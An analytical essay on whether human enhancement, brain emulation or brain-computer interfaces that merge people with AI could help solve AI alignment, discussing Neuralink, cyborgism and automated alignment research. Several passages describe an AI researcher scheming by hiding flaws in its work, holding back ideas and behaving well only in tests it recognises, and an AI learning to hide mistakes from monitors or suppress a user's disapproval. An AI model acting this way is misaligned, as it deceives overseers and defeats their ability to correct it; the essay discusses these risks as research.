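An emulated person would not need to grow up again. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the problem into recording what a brain does, mapping its structure and building a working model of it. Mapping has advanced quickly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's brain, and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

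An emulation needs more than a wiring map, which does not fully show how strongly each connection acts, how chemicals change the neurons' behaviour or how the brain learns. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons, but no model yet faithfully reproduces everything the worm does. Simple models based on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted how some neurons control feeding and grooming. But nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, which makes it hard to check whether a human emulation would be accurate.

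If emulation did work, an emulated researcher would start out no cleverer than the original, but could run faster on faster hardware and work alongside thousands of copies. The research needed for emulation might also help AI developers before it made emulation possible. Understanding how brains learn might be enough to build a brain-like AI, whereas emulating a particular person also requires the details of that person's brain.

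### IQ points and machine ability

A ten-point gain in IQ does not measure how much closer someone has come to a machine's ability, because an IQ score shows where that person stands among other people. The test's makers set the average at 100 and choose the scale so that about 2 per cent of people score above 130. If everyone became cleverer by the same amount and the makers then recalibrated the test, the average would still be 100.

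The IQ scale also means little at the top. On the usual bell curve, an IQ of 200 would occur about once in 76 billion people, so there is no group of people to calibrate it against. A language model can take an IQ test, but its score does not mean the same as a person's. A short test can predict a lot about a person because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. An AI system, however, may solve a research problem in mathematics and then fail at something a child could do. Comparing researchers with AI systems therefore requires testing both on actual tasks, such as finding a flaw in a proof or noticing that a program has hidden its actions.

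### Neurons and transistors

The physical argument that people cannot keep pace with machines starts with speed. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor in an ordinary processor can switch about 2 billion times a second, or ten million times as often. Signals travel along the fastest nerve fibres at about 120 metres a second, while light in a vacuum travels at about 300 million metres a second. Selecting or editing embryos would not change these limits much, because the resulting people would still think with neurons.

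But a machine with parts ten million times faster does not necessarily think ten million times faster. A neuron does more than a transistor, since it combines signals from thousands of others, and billions of neurons work at once. In a separate report for Open Philanthropy in 2020, Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, though he thought the figure could plausibly be a hundred times lower or higher. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second. On these figures, one chip roughly matches one brain in raw calculation, and running a mind a thousand times faster would take at least a thousand chips and a way to divide the work among them.

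That is still a serious advantage, because a company can buy more chips but not more neurons. How much it speeds up research depends on the work. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow, even instant thinking would make the project only five times as fast. Research done entirely on computers, including much of the work on alignment, has fewer such delays.

### Which would arrive first

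A child selected as an embryo in 2026 will be born in 2027 and could start doing research around 2050. The table compares this delay with those of the other methods.

| Method | Possible gain | Delay before it helps research | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | Equivalent of 2 or 3 IQ points, temporarily | None | In use |
| Extra education | 1 to 5 points a year, perhaps less for researchers | A year or more | In use |
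| Embryo selection | About 3 to 7 points with ten embryos | About 24 years | On sale, but unproven |
| Iterated selection | Tens of points in theory | About 24 years after it becomes possible | Untried in humans |
| Gene editing | Unknown, possibly large | About 24 years after it becomes safe | Not possible on the scale required |
| Whole brain emulation | Greater speed and many copies | Unknown, but no childhood | No complete emulation of any animal |

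The AI Futures Project's forecasts put advanced AI as early as the late 2020s, when a child selected in 2026 would be a toddler. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reported that the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041. By July 2026, Metaculus's date for the first general AI system was October 2032, when the child would be five. If either the AI Futures Project's forecast or the 2026 Metaculus forecast is right, genetic enhancement will come too late unless AI development stops, and adults will have to rely on drugs, education and the abilities they already have.

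The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expected artificial general intelligence to take much longer. Their median forecast gave an 80 per cent chance that it would exist by 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. Together, these figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050, so embryo selection would probably produce some researchers in time, though they would be few and inexperienced. The survey also required AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and weaker systems could become dangerous sooner.

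A long pause in AI development could make slow methods of enhancement useful. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. On those figures, a 24-year pause would cut the risk to 26 per cent without any enhancement. If enhanced researchers then doubled the rate of progress, they would remove the remaining risk in 13 years instead of 26. But an 8 per cent increase in the number of exceptional people would not double the rate. Doubling it would require much wider use of embryo selection or a much more powerful technique.

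The pause would also have to last. With a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 24 years. McAleese points out that other dangers, such as engineered diseases, would build up in the meantime, since there would be no aligned superintelligence to help prevent them. Hardware might also keep improving, so AI could advance very suddenly once the pause ended. Governments could reduce that danger by restricting chips as well, but this might slow whole brain emulation, which would need enormous computing power.

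## Whether connecting brains to AI would give the AI human goals

Some people argue that an AI merged with a person would share that person's aims, so nobody would need to specify its goals. No existing device works this way. The devices companies are testing pass a person's commands to a computer, and an AI that acts on those commands still has to work out what the person meant.

### The case for merging

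In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that AI embedded in people's bodies and brains would reflect human values because it would be part of us. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a single team whose members care about one another would be better. He counted both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot as forms of merging.

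Altman thought the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media affects how they feel. He also wrote that the algorithms optimise for what their creators tell them to, and that he found them very hard to resist. The example fits his argument poorly, because by his own account this early merger had made him serve other people's goals.

Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, has described its aim as a "symbiosis" of humans and AI, according to t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt*. Explaining how this might work in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said the cortex, which plans and reasons, is much more intelligent than the limbic system, which he associated with basic drives, yet spends most of its effort satisfying those drives. He suggested that an AI could be a third layer, more intelligent than the other two, that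 serves them both.

Neuroscientists consider this division of the brain into cortex and limbic system too tidy, but it is a fair counterexample to the claim that a more capable system can never serve a less capable one. It gives less reason to think that an AI would serve the person connected to it. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together, depend on the same body and learn from the same pleasures and pains. A company trains an AI separately, on other objectives, and the AI can keep running after the person dies. Even within the brain the arrangement is imperfect, since people take drugs to get pleasure without the things that pleasure evolved to encourage. A much more capable AI layer might find more such shortcuts.

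### What the devices can do

Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* explains that Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, uses an implant with 1,024 electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Software turns the signals they pick up into commands for a computer. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and uses the implant to move a cursor, which lets him do things such as play chess. The implant reads signals from his brain and puts no AI into it, so Vance's description of AI as "fused right into his brain" in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile of Arbaugh, is misleading.

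Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary based entirely on the company's own publications. The company measures their cursor control in bits per second. A correct choice among 1,024 (2¹⁰) equally likely squares on a screen carries 10 bits, so making one such choice every second without mistakes is 10 bits a second. Neuralink says people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second, and that several of its participants had reached this range and one had exceeded it. No regulator has yet approved the implant for use outside trials.

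In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a new record of 11.32 bits a second. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) cautions that the figure comes from the company itself and that laboratories use different tasks and calculations. As a very rough comparison, the best participant in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Progress has been steady, but far short of the "orders of magnitude" improvement Musk has predicted.

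Implants can also turn attempted speech or typing into text. Neuralink reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a rival device from academic researchers that let a paralysed person type 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong.

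Other companies want faster or less invasive connections. In January 2026, OpenAI took part in a seed round for Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. The round was about $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery. Kurzweil has joined Subsense, whose planned system involves snorting nanoparticles, according to Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

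### Where the planning happens

In late October 2026, Neuralink described a prototype that connects its implant to an AI agent. The user thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent built on Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI, carries it out on the computer by itself. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink published no figures for the prototype's speed or accuracy.

Using Grok through a brain implant could be enormously useful to somebody who cannot speak or move. But the person still supplies a short instruction, and Grok does the planning. An instruction to book the cheapest flight leaves out sleep and the journey to the airport whether it comes from an implant or a keyboard, so the implant does not narrow the gap between the stated goal and the intended one.

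Decoding the brain's signals adds another source of error. If each word has a 5.8 per cent chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, a 20-word instruction has about a 30 per cent chance of being decoded correctly. Losing the word "not" could reverse its meaning. Users can correct mistakes before sending an instruction, but that takes time, so developers have a reason to let AI guess what the person meant. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects high-bandwidth interfaces to benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" and work reliably with "limited and noisy signals".

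Such guesses can influence what the person says. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, lost the ability to speak because of a disease. In 2025 he answered questions on X, and Grok suggested and drafted some of his replies. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* discusses the concern that this made it hard to tell what Smith meant from what Grok suggested. Smith could read each draft and reject it, so he remained in control of his replies. An agent that takes hundreds of actions between instructions gives its user less opportunity to review and reject them.

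### What a faster connection would change

On 30 October 2026 Musk predicted that the output of Neuralink's device would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". A faster connection would not by itself supply what short instructions leave out, because the person still has to produce the extra information.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. They found similar rates in other activities, such as playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so almost none of this information affects what people do. Zheng and Meister predicted that Elon Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits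 a second however many electrodes he had in his brain, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

At that rate, an eight-hour day carries 10 × 60 × 60 × 8 = 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, which is smaller than many small photo files. A year of 250 such days carries 9 megabytes.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) objected in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* that this estimate ignores the fast and largely unconscious work of controlling the body. Somebody walking over rough ground constantly makes small adjustments that a count of deliberate choices leaves out. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right that the brain does more than Zheng and Meister's figure suggests, but most of this extra information is about how the person keeps their balance, and an AI would learn very little from it about what they want.

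*Think Fast*, a paper from another implant company, Paradromics, reports more than 200 bits a second, over twenty times the rate first reported for devices such as Neuralink's. The company obtained this figure in sheep, by using their brain activity to identify the sounds they were hearing. This is evidence that the hardware can carry a lot of information, but the sheep did not have to decide anything. To give instructions at 200 bits a second, a person would have to make decisions twenty times faster than the people Zheng and Meister describe.

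People cooperate well at 10 bits a second, so the low rate does not by itself rule out the merging proposal. One colleague can say "deal with it" to another and get roughly the right result, because the other already knows what matters and cares about it. An AI could work from equally short instructions if it understood people's goals and pursued them, but giving it those goals is the alignment problem. A faster connection would make an AI that already had the right goals more convenient to use, but it would not supply those goals if they were missing.

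A faster connection could still help people correct a system before it did much harm. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2017) recorded the brain's response when people watched a robot make a mistake, then used this signal to correct the robot's choice between two targets. Such a signal can carry a reaction the person never put into words and might catch omissions that no written instruction would cover. But it works only for mistakes the person notices. If developers trained an AI to avoid the signal, the AI might learn to hide its mistakes, just as models can learn to hide their reasoning from monitors. If the device could also stimulate the brain, the AI might be able to suppress the person's disapproval directly.

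People would also need to understand what the system was doing. An agent writing 100 words a second would produce 2.88 million words in eight hours. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 24 eight-hour days to read them. Sending the words straight into the brain would save time only if the brain could understand them faster.

### When the AI takes part in thinking

A deeper merger would make AI components part of a person's own reasoning, so the person would not have to send instructions to a separate system. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered what might happen to people in a world with superintelligence. They could die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or integrate by becoming superintelligent themselves. He favoured integration, but thought people would probably have to give up their biological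 brains eventually to match the machines' speed and capacity. He suggested replacing the brain gradually because he thought this was most likely to preserve the person.

Susan Schneider is more doubtful in *Artificial You* (2019), warning that a person who merges with AI may not survive. Many changes to a mind, or a few drastic ones, might produce a different person who merely remembers being the first. Nobody knows whether computer chips can support consciousness, so replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it could end a person's experience. Her warning matters even to someone who does not worry about identity, because if the original person no longer exists, the merger has not kept that person's goals in charge.

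Whether the human's or the AI's goals would govern a merged mind depends on how the two parts share the work. Suppose the AI part searches a thousand possible plans and shows the person five. The person chooses freely among those five, but the AI has already rejected the other 995. If it rejects plans by a slightly wrong standard, the combined system will pursue a slightly wrong goal, even though every final choice feels like the person's own. The more often the AI's suggestions work, the less reason the person has to question them.

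The person might find this hard to notice. Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that secretly favoured one side. The assistant changed what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards.

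Existing brain implants can change preferences too. Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had preferred the Rolling Stones, but some months after the treatment began he became devoted to Johnny Cash. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he lost interest in Cash and went back to his old favourites. He knew his taste had changed, but while the device was running he did not want to change it back. This is a single case, and the change was harmless.

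A person merging with an AI could write down their values beforehand, ask friends to watch for changes, or switch the AI components off from time to time. These precautions might reveal a change in values, but while the components were running, the person would judge the change by the new values and might consider it an improvement. Once the components had replaced parts of the brain, the person could no longer switch them off.

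The merging proposal is most plausible for added components that start with no goals and learn inside the brain, from the same pleasures and pains as the rest of it. Such a component would resemble Musk's cortex much more than Grok does. Because it would depend on one person's experience, it would have to learn at about human speed, and so would lack much of what makes AI powerful. A company that wanted quicker results would install a component it had already trained, and would then have to make sure the training had given it the right goals.

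### Evidence from human and AI teams

Chess programs are now so strong that a person working with one can add very little. For a long time before that, it seemed that a person and a computer together would beat either alone. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against opponents who included grandmasters using computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to consult and which positions to examine further. Arbaugh's implant lets him choose his own moves. If a program chose them for him, he would win far more games, but the program would be playing instead of him.

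*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding the AI tended to help when the human was better, but adding the human tended to hurt when the AI was better.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
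|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at recognising birds could also tell when to trust the AI, while people who were poor at spotting fake reviews overruled the AI when they should not have. These experiments ended in 2023, so they used much weaker AI systems than today's. As AI systems improve, people wrongly overrule them more often, unless people also get better at knowing when to defer.

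Later work suggests that a lot can go wrong when people communicate with AI. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Working alone, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, which was no better than a control group who used whatever methods they liked at home. Many users left out important symptoms or did not use the model's correct suggestions. Newer models might ask better questions, but users with a faster connection to the model would still not have known which symptoms mattered.

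People also misjudge how much AI is helping them. In a METR trial published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. A follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools were probably saving time, though METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers did not want to work without AI. The original result is out of date as a measure of the tools, but it is still a reason not to rely on people whose brains are connected to AI to judge how well the connection is working.

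All these studies measured performance, and none tested whether an AI acquires a person's goals by working with them. They suggest that once the AI is better than the person at a task, keeping the person involved can worsen performance, which owners could avoid by letting the AI work alone.

### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism* (2023), an essay by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher Janus, proposes merging humans with AI without surgery or independent AI agents. Alignment researchers would use language models as an extension of their own thinking. The human would remain the only agent, supplying the goals and long-term direction, while the model supplied ideas and text. Kees and Janus preferred base models, which continue text and have had no further training to act as assistants.

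One tool for this, Loom, generates several continuations of a text. The researcher picks one, edits it if necessary and asks for more, so the document grows into a branching tree. This avoids handing a long project to a system with a badly specified goal. At each step, the researcher can see what the system has produced and go back to an earlier branch.

How much control a person gains by choosing among a model's continuations depends on the continuations offered. Choosing one of eight carries 3 bits of information. A continuation of 100 words, at about five letters a word and one bit a letter, carries roughly 500, so the person contributes a tiny part of the information in the text. The choice can still be decisive, but if all eight continuations make the same mistake, choosing among them cannot remove it. A researcher who knows the subject well could write something better, so the method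 suits experts more than people who need the model to tell them what is true.

A base model can also imitate the goal-seeking people and machines in its training data, so it may not stay as passive as the proposal requires. Kees and Janus acknowledged that their tools might fail to speed up alignment research, or might also speed up the development of more capable AI. The greatest difficulty now is that companies have put most of their effort into agents that work for hours without supervision, because customers want finished work. A researcher who insists on choosing every paragraph will produce much less than one who lets an agent write the whole report. Cyborgism is therefore better suited to research where a wrong direction would have serious consequences than to replacing agents throughout the economy.

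### People who build separate AI

Even a perfect merger would give human goals only to the AI that took part in it. In his argument about two competing species, Altman assumes that merging would leave only one side, but somebody could still build another AI outside the merger. Hudson (2017) similarly objected in *We're not in the merge* that Altman assumed the machines would want to bring people with them.

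Companies are already developing both AI that connects to brains and AI that works on its own. OpenAI invested in Merge Labs while building agents that work without a person attached, and Neuralink's prototype passes its tasks to such an agent. The Nation (2026) contrasts Altman's 2017 post with his statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them". Whatever Altman intends, an agent that can work alone may augment people or replace them, depending on how its owner uses it.

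Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* predicts that people will keep building powerful AI, because limits strict enough to prevent it would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. It concludes that people will need to merge with machines faster to keep their grasp on the world. This is a reasonable case for developing interfaces, but it accepts that separate AI will exist, so it is also a case for aligning that AI.

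Competition would make separate AI systems hard to avoid. Suppose a project requires 1,000 decisions. A merged person who spends ten seconds on each needs nearly three hours, while an AI that takes a tenth of a second finishes in under two minutes. The person could keep up by approving decisions in batches or leaving most of them to the AI component. But the more the person did this, the more the merged system would resemble a separate AI, with the component's goals determining more of its behavior.

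## Whether enhanced people would have safe goals and could solve alignment

The best argument for human enhancement is that it could help us align AI. Governments would halt development of the most capable AI systems, and nobody would build a superintelligence until enhanced researchers had worked out how to align it. This plan depends on three claims that need different evidence: that enhanced people would be safer than an unaligned AI, that they would be safe enough to hold great power, and that they would succeed at alignment.

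### Knowing when a solution works

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable, but today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had learned how to make gold. Scientists can usually learn from such mistakes when an experiment fails, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

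Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they would not. As evidence that something like this is possible, they point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very few observations, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground.

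Suppose that 5 per cent of proposed alignment solutions would work, and that researchers trust 90 per cent of the good proposals but also 20 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would trust 45 that work and 190 that don't, so a trusted proposal would have only a 19 per cent chance of working. If enhanced researchers had no better ideas but trusted only 1 per cent of the bad proposals, the chance would rise to 83 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, they would have to trust no more than about one in 2,000 bad proposals.

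Greater intelligence may not bring this kind of self-knowledge. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who did better on cognitive tests were no better at recognising their own biases, and were slightly more likely to think they were less biased than others. Einstein is an awkward example, because he spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they want people beyond Einstein's level, but we can only guess whether such people would know when they were wrong, because nobody has met any.

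To test part of this guess, enhanced researchers could predict the results of experiments before running them, and others could count how often the confident predictions failed. But a good record on these predictions might not carry over to the parts of alignment that experiments can't settle.

Yudkowsky and Soares attach several conditions to their plan. The researchers should start out visibly altruistic, be enhanced only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. There should be many of them, and they would need years or decades. The AI companies would also have to shut down first, since even very clever people probably couldn't align a superintelligence under the pressure of a race. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want the world to look into other options too.

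The halt would have to last longer than some advocates of slowing AI have suggested. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 would then be 13. Unless somebody finds a way to enhance adults substantially, that delay would end before enhanced people could begin the research. Yudkowsky and Soares say that biotechnology researchers have told them of promising near-term approaches, but give no timetable.

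### Enhanced people or AI researchers

Most AI companies hope to hand much of alignment research to AI instead. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith compares this with relying on unenhanced people and with "enhanced human labor". He focuses mainly on an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

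Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP, which could then do the rest of the work much faster. He supports cautious efforts to enhance people, and thinks they might be the only way forward if people can't build an alignment MVP or if research at the level of the best human experts isn't enough. But someone who thinks such research isn't enough has to explain why slightly better researchers would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people just above today's best might finally know which of their ideas worked.

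The main advantage of enhanced people is that they should be easier to trust than AIs. An AI doing research might be scheming, or deliberately undermining its developers to gain power. Carlsmith points out that a schemer could hide flaws in its research, hold back good ideas, and behave well in any test it recognised. Developers would have to prevent scheming, detect it, or get useful work out of a schemer despite it, a prospect Carlsmith finds frightening. Enhanced people should have human motives by default, so nobody would have to work out how to instil them.

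Some AI research is easy to check because it aims to improve a single number, such as a benchmark score. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is more like ordinary science, in which people can test a claim with an experiment or check a proof. But some of it, he thinks, is more like philosophy, in which people can do little except think about whether an argument is right, and have often failed to agree. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. Chen and colleagues tested automated researchers on the easier kind of problem, with measurable answers.

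A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that AI development could have a permanent advantage over alignment, because companies can use revenue to judge whether their AI has become more capable and can try again after a failure, whereas only fallible people can judge whether an AI is aligned. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that AIs doing alignment research could also fail without scheming, because early successes would make people complacent about errors they were already bad at catching.

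Enhanced researchers' safety arguments would still be hard to check. A government deciding whether to build a superintelligence they had designed would probably be unable to follow their argument that it was safe, just as if an AI had written it. The government could ask other enhanced researchers to look for mistakes, but people who had trained together and worked in the same institution might all overlook the same one. Human researchers would be more likely than a scheming AI to report their doubts honestly, but that would not help if none of them had noticed the mistake.

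Enhanced biological researchers would also take a long time to develop and would work slowly. Whole brain emulation is the only form of enhancement Carlsmith knows of that avoids this, and he expects even emulation to need a significant slowdown in AI development. In *AI for AI safety* he suggests using AI to help develop enhancement. He would not rely on a long pause or on emulation, but he thinks automated research could support either. If that research produced good evidence that alignment was too hard for present methods, governments would have more reason to stop AI development.

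### What enhancement does to the pace of AI research

Unless AI development is halted, enhanced people would also build AI faster. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, expected enhancement to "hasten the day when machines overtake us", but still thought that having more competent people oversee the transition would be beneficial on balance.

Whether this is right depends on how much enhancement speeds up each kind of research. Suppose that, at the present rate, superintelligence is 20 years away and alignment needs 30 years of work.

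| AI research speeds up | Alignment research speeds up | Years until superintelligence | Alignment work done, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 20 | 20 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 10 | 20 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 10 | 30 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 6.7 | 13.3 |

The amount of alignment work done before superintelligence arrives depends only on how fast alignment research moves relative to AI capabilities research. If enhancement doubles both speeds, superintelligence that was twenty years away arrives in ten, and people are just as well prepared as they would have been. They would, however, spend ten fewer years exposed to dangers such as nuclear war. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls these state risks, which add up for as long as the world remains in a vulnerable state, and contrasts them with step risks, which come from a single event such as building the first superintelligence.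 McAleese estimates the total state risk at only about 0.003 per cent a year, and by that estimate shortening the wait would bring little benefit.

The case for enhancement therefore depends mostly on whether it would help alignment more than it would help AI development. McAleese, drawing on *Superintelligence*, gives two reasons to think so. Developers can make AI more capable by trial and error, while alignment may need foresight and mathematical ability because people might not get a second attempt. Smarter people might also be more likely to see why alignment matters. In an interview reposted in Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter*, Bostrom similarly suggested that smarter people would make scientific progress less like a billion monkeys at typewriters and more through "insight and purpose".

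This is plausible, but the effect of enhancement also depends on which field enhanced people choose to enter. If enhancement made a person three times as good at alignment and only twice as good at AI development, but AI companies hired nine out of ten enhanced people, enhancement could easily speed up AI development more than alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by putting the halt first. With AI development close to a standstill, even a small improvement in alignment research would leave people better prepared, provided the enhanced researchers did not help somebody evade the halt.

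Enhanced researchers may arrive too late, so McAleese suggests alternatives that people could start on now. Researchers could turn alignment into concrete problems with benchmarks, or break hard problems into smaller ones that less exceptional people could solve. If this worked, trial and error would become useful in alignment too, reducing the need for people with extraordinary foresight.

### Human motives and great power

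The claim that modestly enhanced people would be safer than an unaligned AI is the best supported of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They would also need air and food, and have unenhanced friends and relatives. People already differ widely in intelligence, and the most intelligent people don't seem to have alien desires. This evidence covers only the existing range of intelligence, so it weakens the further enhancement goes beyond that range.

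But being safer than an unaligned superintelligence is a low standard, and many dictators would meet it. Carlsmith argues that the usual reasons for expecting an AI to seek power apply with similar force to an agent with human-like motives. In his view, people are comfortable living among other people largely because no individual can do very much. Hardly anyone has ever had a good chance of gaining power over everyone else, so there is little historical evidence that people would usually refuse it. He therefore concludes that nobody should assume enhanced people would be safe if they had the same opportunities to take over as an advanced AI.

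People are also poorly suited to some of the safety measures developers would like to use on AI. Carlsmith notes that humans may be reasonably nice but are not especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or switch them off. An enhanced researcher might have good moral reasons to refuse to be constantly watched or to have the enhancement reversed.

Decent motives do not guarantee safe conclusions either. Von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky and Soares use as a benchmark for the intelligence they want, advocated a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union after the Second World War. He appears to have thought that nuclear war was coming and that waiting would make it worse. A group of people like him in control of a superintelligence might reason similarly about a rival country.

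A good institution could reduce the danger considerably. If it employs 100 researchers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to seize power, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is willing. If seizing power takes ten people, the chance that at least ten are willing is less than one in ten million. But people persuade one another, and a respected leader could win over many colleagues at once, so the real chance would be much higher. The institution would also answer to some government, which might want to use the researchers' work for itself.

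Choosing altruistic recruits is hard because visible altruism is only a proxy for good character, and somebody who wanted control of a superintelligence would have a strong reason to display it. The most powerful biological enhancement methods work on embryos, whose character nobody can assess. An institution could wait until enhanced children had grown up and hire the most trustworthy, but those it rejected would be just as clever, and some might work for its rivals.

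Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They think an institution could deal with such problems, though not necessarily easily, and that corporations have much less hope of safely growing superintelligences they don't understand. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the enhanced group would be safe enough. The plan would be safer if the researchers could only propose a design, and other people decided whether to build it and who would control it.

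### The debate about moral enhancement

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that cognitive enhancement could endanger humanity unless moral enhancement accompanied it. Their argument, developed in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), begins with the claim that it is usually easier to do great harm than great good. Most people could kill several strangers in a day but will never have the chance to save as many. Cognitive enhancement would speed up scientific progress, which puts more destructive power into more hands, and a few malicious people would be enough to cause a disaster.

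The argument works even if hardly anyone is malicious. Suppose one person in a million would destroy civilisation if they could. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 0.1 per cent, and with a hundred thousand people it rises to nearly 10 per cent.

Persson and Savulescu thought that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes might eventually strengthen them. They suggested in 2008 that a safe and effective method should be compulsory, like education.

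The philosopher John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that technology making people unable to do wrong would take away their freedom. He held that there is no virtue in doing what one must. He also argued that being good depends heavily on reasoning about what to do, so cognitive enhancement is itself a way to improve people morally. Persson and Savulescu replied that a person whose conscience makes cruelty unthinkable is no less free than anyone else.

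Other critics said Persson and Savulescu had overlooked how cleverer people could reduce danger. Elizabeth Fenton (2010) argued that people might need cognitive enhancement to make the scientific progress on which moral enhancement depends. Verdoux (2010), in *Risk Mysterianism and Cognitive Boosters*, argued that some existential risks may be too complex, or the wrong type of problem, for present human minds to evaluate. He thought enhancement could help with both.

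Harris's argument about reasoning works better for people than for an AI, because most people already care about others and could serve them better by thinking more clearly. But it does not help with the malicious minority, who would also think more clearly. His argument about freedom is weaker when applied to a small group with exceptional power. Countries already require two people to agree before launching a nuclear missile, and few would say this insults the officers' virtue.

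Persson and Savulescu worried most about destructive power reaching millions of people, whereas enhancing a few hundred alignment researchers could concentrate it in that small group. The failings to worry about would be ambition, group loyalty and honest error, which a drug that made people kinder to their colleagues would not cure. De Dreu and colleagues (2011) found that the hormone oxytocin, often suggested as a moral enhancer, made men favour their own group. If it does have this effect, it could make such a team more willing to seize power together, though later studies have raised doubts about how much sniffing oxytocin affects behaviour at all.

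### Emulated researchers

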